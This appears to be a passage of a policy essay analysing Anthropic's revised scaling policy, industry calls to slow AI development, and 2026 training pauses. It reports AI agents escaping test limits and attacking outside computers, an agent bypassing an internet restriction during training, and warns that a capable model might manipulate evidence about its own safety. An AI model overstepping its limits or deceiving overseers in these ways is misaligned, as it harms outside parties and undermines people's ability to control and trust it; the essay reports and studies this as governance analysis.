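Anthropic's policy had once included a lower threshold too. From March 2025, it covered models that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the danger that the model would pursue goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

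Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy and removed the lower threshold, just as it was getting hard to tell whether the company's models had reached it. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Opus 4.6 was the reason, and the new risk reports cover some of what the threshold covered.

The new version also dropped Anthropic's best-known commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, write that the company had described its policy as a promise not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it couldn't provide those safeguards in time, it would have to pause. But the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival, and the second let it do so if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent precautions. Many people nevertheless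 thought the promise was binding, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic didn't correct them.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials finished only after stronger models had appeared. Meanwhile, the American government had become more concerned with competitiveness than with safety. Some of the planned precautions, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, were also beyond any single company. The research institute RAND had called that protection "currently not possible".

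Competition was the main reason for the revision. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, also argued that if crossing a threshold could force a company to pause, the company has a reason not to admit that it has crossed it.

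Chris Painter, METR's policy director, had reviewed an early draft of the new policy. He told TIME, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), that the change showed Anthropic thought it had to go into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with capabilities. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treated the change as a question of trust. He pointed out that Karnofsky considered the old commitments a mistake but had not been at the company when it made them. Someone who had joined or supported Anthropic because of those commitments had less reason to rely on the new ones.

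Williams and Freund, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also disliked the revision at first. They thought a pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act, and that a report admitting high risks while the company carries on would attract much less attention. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They argued that if Anthropic thinks only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. They eventually took a more favourable view, because they doubted that Anthropic would have kept the old promise and thought it was better for the company to say so openly.

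Their argument excuses the change, but it also shows that a company's long-term promises are a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic's promise was easy to make in 2023, when the conditions for a pause seemed far away, but it became harder to keep as those conditions approached. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, so the expectation of much more capable AI, rather than an accident, led it to loosen its restraints.

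Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model above the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks its lead is significant. If it led by six months and considered a lead of less than two months insignificant, this promise would give it at most four months for extra safety work. In the second situation, every competitor with a model above the threshold has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor.

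In April Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause in other circumstances, and it states in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so. But every company is free to pause, so the clarification doesn't replace the old promise.

### The calls to slow down

A few months after weakening its own promise, Anthropic said the whole industry might need to slow down. In a June 2026 blog post, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Clark and Favaro thought this trend was leading towards AI that could design and train its own successors.

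According to Scientific American, Anthropic thought it would be good for the world "to have the option" of slowing or temporarily pausing the most advanced development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. That is more cautious than Fortune's description of the post as a call for an industry-wide pause. Gizmodo quotes a passage that begins "If it were possible to effectively slow the development of this technology", and notes the comparison with Cold War arms control. Such agreements require each side to be able to check that the other is complying. Countries could count missiles, but an inspector at a data centre can't easily tell whether its computers are training a dangerous model or serving ordinary customers.

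The post's argument follows from the expectation of an intelligence explosion. But Anthropic was also preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, and investors may like to hear that its AI is close to improving itself. The figures don't prove that it is. Engineers who ship eight times as much code aren't necessarily making eight times as much progress, since some of that code may be routine or unnecessary.

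The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. It asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if necessary. Its signatories included Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. Both companies endorsed it within hours, according to Fortune (2026). Asking for a mechanism for future use is consistent with worry about a forecast. But AI agents from OpenAI also escaped the limits of a test and caused harm outside the company that month, so the date alone doesn't show how much of the support came from the forecast.

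### What led to the pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after discovering that their models had acted outside permitted limits. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had suspended some outside security tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Both companies asked METR to review the incidents.

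Some people in the industry credited the July letter with these pauses. A commentator who posts as Roon called them a possible success for the campaign, but added, "Next time let's do it proactively before there's any absurd loss of control events." The letter may have made it easier for executives to stop, because they had just signed a public statement in favour of being able to do so. But neither company announced a similar training pause when the letter appeared, and an ordinary software company would probably also suspend a system that had attacked someone else's computers.

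One decision in August came closer to how a safety framework should work, because an assessment of what a model could do led to a restriction before its release. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. The July incident had probably made everyone more cautious, though, and the threshold concerned hacking, not research. In September, after this delay, OpenAI classed the model as "Critical" but still began to release it, with limits on its use for hacking.

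Amodei made a fuller case for slowing down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry, and he proposed outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Amodei reasoned from an intelligence explosion, but he also had a more receptive audience after the summer's incidents.

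Evaluators embedded in Anthropic could fill a gap in its policy by noticing problems while a model is still in training. Under the July version, outside reviewers receive a risk report at about the same time as the board and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic must arrange a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a model has crossed the research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. But noticing a problem wouldn't give embedded evaluators the power to stop the work, and the company could restrict their access. Outsiders may also have to take the evaluators' word for what happened, as they did when Anthropic redacted METR's November report.

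In late September OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had bypassed a restriction on internet access during training, and the Associated Press to incidents earlier in the summer. Either way, OpenAI was reacting to something that had already gone wrong. Days later Reuters reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests. That decision was more preventive, since it kept a problem found in testing from reaching the public.

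### The same belief as a reason to race and to slow down

A company that expects an intelligence explosion may want to reach it first. If the first self-improving AI could gain a lasting advantage over every other system, whoever builds it may determine what happens to everyone else. A developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals will think the world is safer if it builds that AI first. It also has to keep its models close to the most advanced ones to study the most dangerous models and to influence governments.

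The case for slowing down relies on the same forecast. If AI might go from helping researchers to surpassing them within months, people will have little time to fix mistakes once that begins, so they have to solve the safety problems beforehand. That makes each extra month of preparation more valuable than it would be if progress were gradual.

Which of the two arguments holds can depend on how much competition reduces safety, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a careful company would build a safe superintelligence 80% of the time, and its careless rival only 40% of the time. If the careful company drops out, the chance of a safe result is 40%. If it competes and wins half the time, the chance rises to 60%. But competition leaves both companies less time for precautions. If hurrying lowers each company's chance of building a safe system by 20 percentage points, the overall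 chance falls back to 40%, and competing makes no difference to safety. If it lowers them by 25 points, the overall chance is 35%, which is worse than if the careful company had stayed out.

The benefit of racing depends heavily on how much safer one company is than the other. If their chances of building a safe system were 62% and 58%, even a two-point loss from hurrying would cancel the benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic employ people with similar training, many of whom have worked at both, and each company has had models that broke out of their limits. Employees at either company may still be right that theirs is more careful, but they need good evidence that the difference is large. An agreement that removed the pressure to hurry would avoid the problem, but neither company can make one alone.

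Anthropic tries to combine the two arguments by promising to delay if it is clearly ahead. The company would race to gain a lead and then use that lead to make its AI safe. An intelligence explosion could undermine the plan by shortening the lead. A company six months ahead of a rival would be only three months ahead if AI doubled the speed of research at both. If only the leader had AI researchers, its lead could grow while it used them to build more capable models, but its rivals would start to catch up once it paused.

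The leading company could instead assign its AI researchers to safety problems, in line with Pachocki's argument for building more powerful AI. A thousand of them working nonstop might achieve more in three months than a human team could in several years. The company would then have to decide whether to trust their results when, as Anthropic warns, a capable model might be able to manipulate the evidence about its own safety.

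Most of what the companies did before the summer of 2026 fits the racing argument. OpenAI removed its cap on profits, and its new principles omit its promise to assist a rival. Anthropic dropped a promise that might have made it stop while others continued. OpenAI has not named a competitor careful and advanced enough to deserve its help, even though several forecasters think AGI could arrive within two years. But companies that wanted only revenue and market share would have done much the same.

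Support for rules that bind everyone is harder to explain by profit alone, because companies usually resist restrictions on their main product. A developer that races only because it fears careless rivals should welcome such rules, and both companies endorsed the July letter. But the leading companies could benefit from a slowdown that preserved their lead, and a mechanism for use "if needed" required nothing of them on the day they signed. Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators is somewhat better evidence, because it gives outsiders a chance to find embarrassing problems.

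The August pauses came after incidents and lasted weeks. A company guided mainly by the slowing argument would have paused before anything went wrong and stayed paused until it had solved the problem it was worried about. Pausing did lose the companies time during a close race, so executives were willing to give up something for safety, but OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and began releasing its new flagship model six days later.

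METR's November finding is a better test because it concerns the speed of research, not a security failure. If expecting an intelligence explosion is enough to make a company slow down, this kind of evidence should do it. Under the July policy, however, Anthropic could conclude that it had crossed the research threshold and still not be required to pause, unless it had a clear lead or all its competitors at that level were safer.
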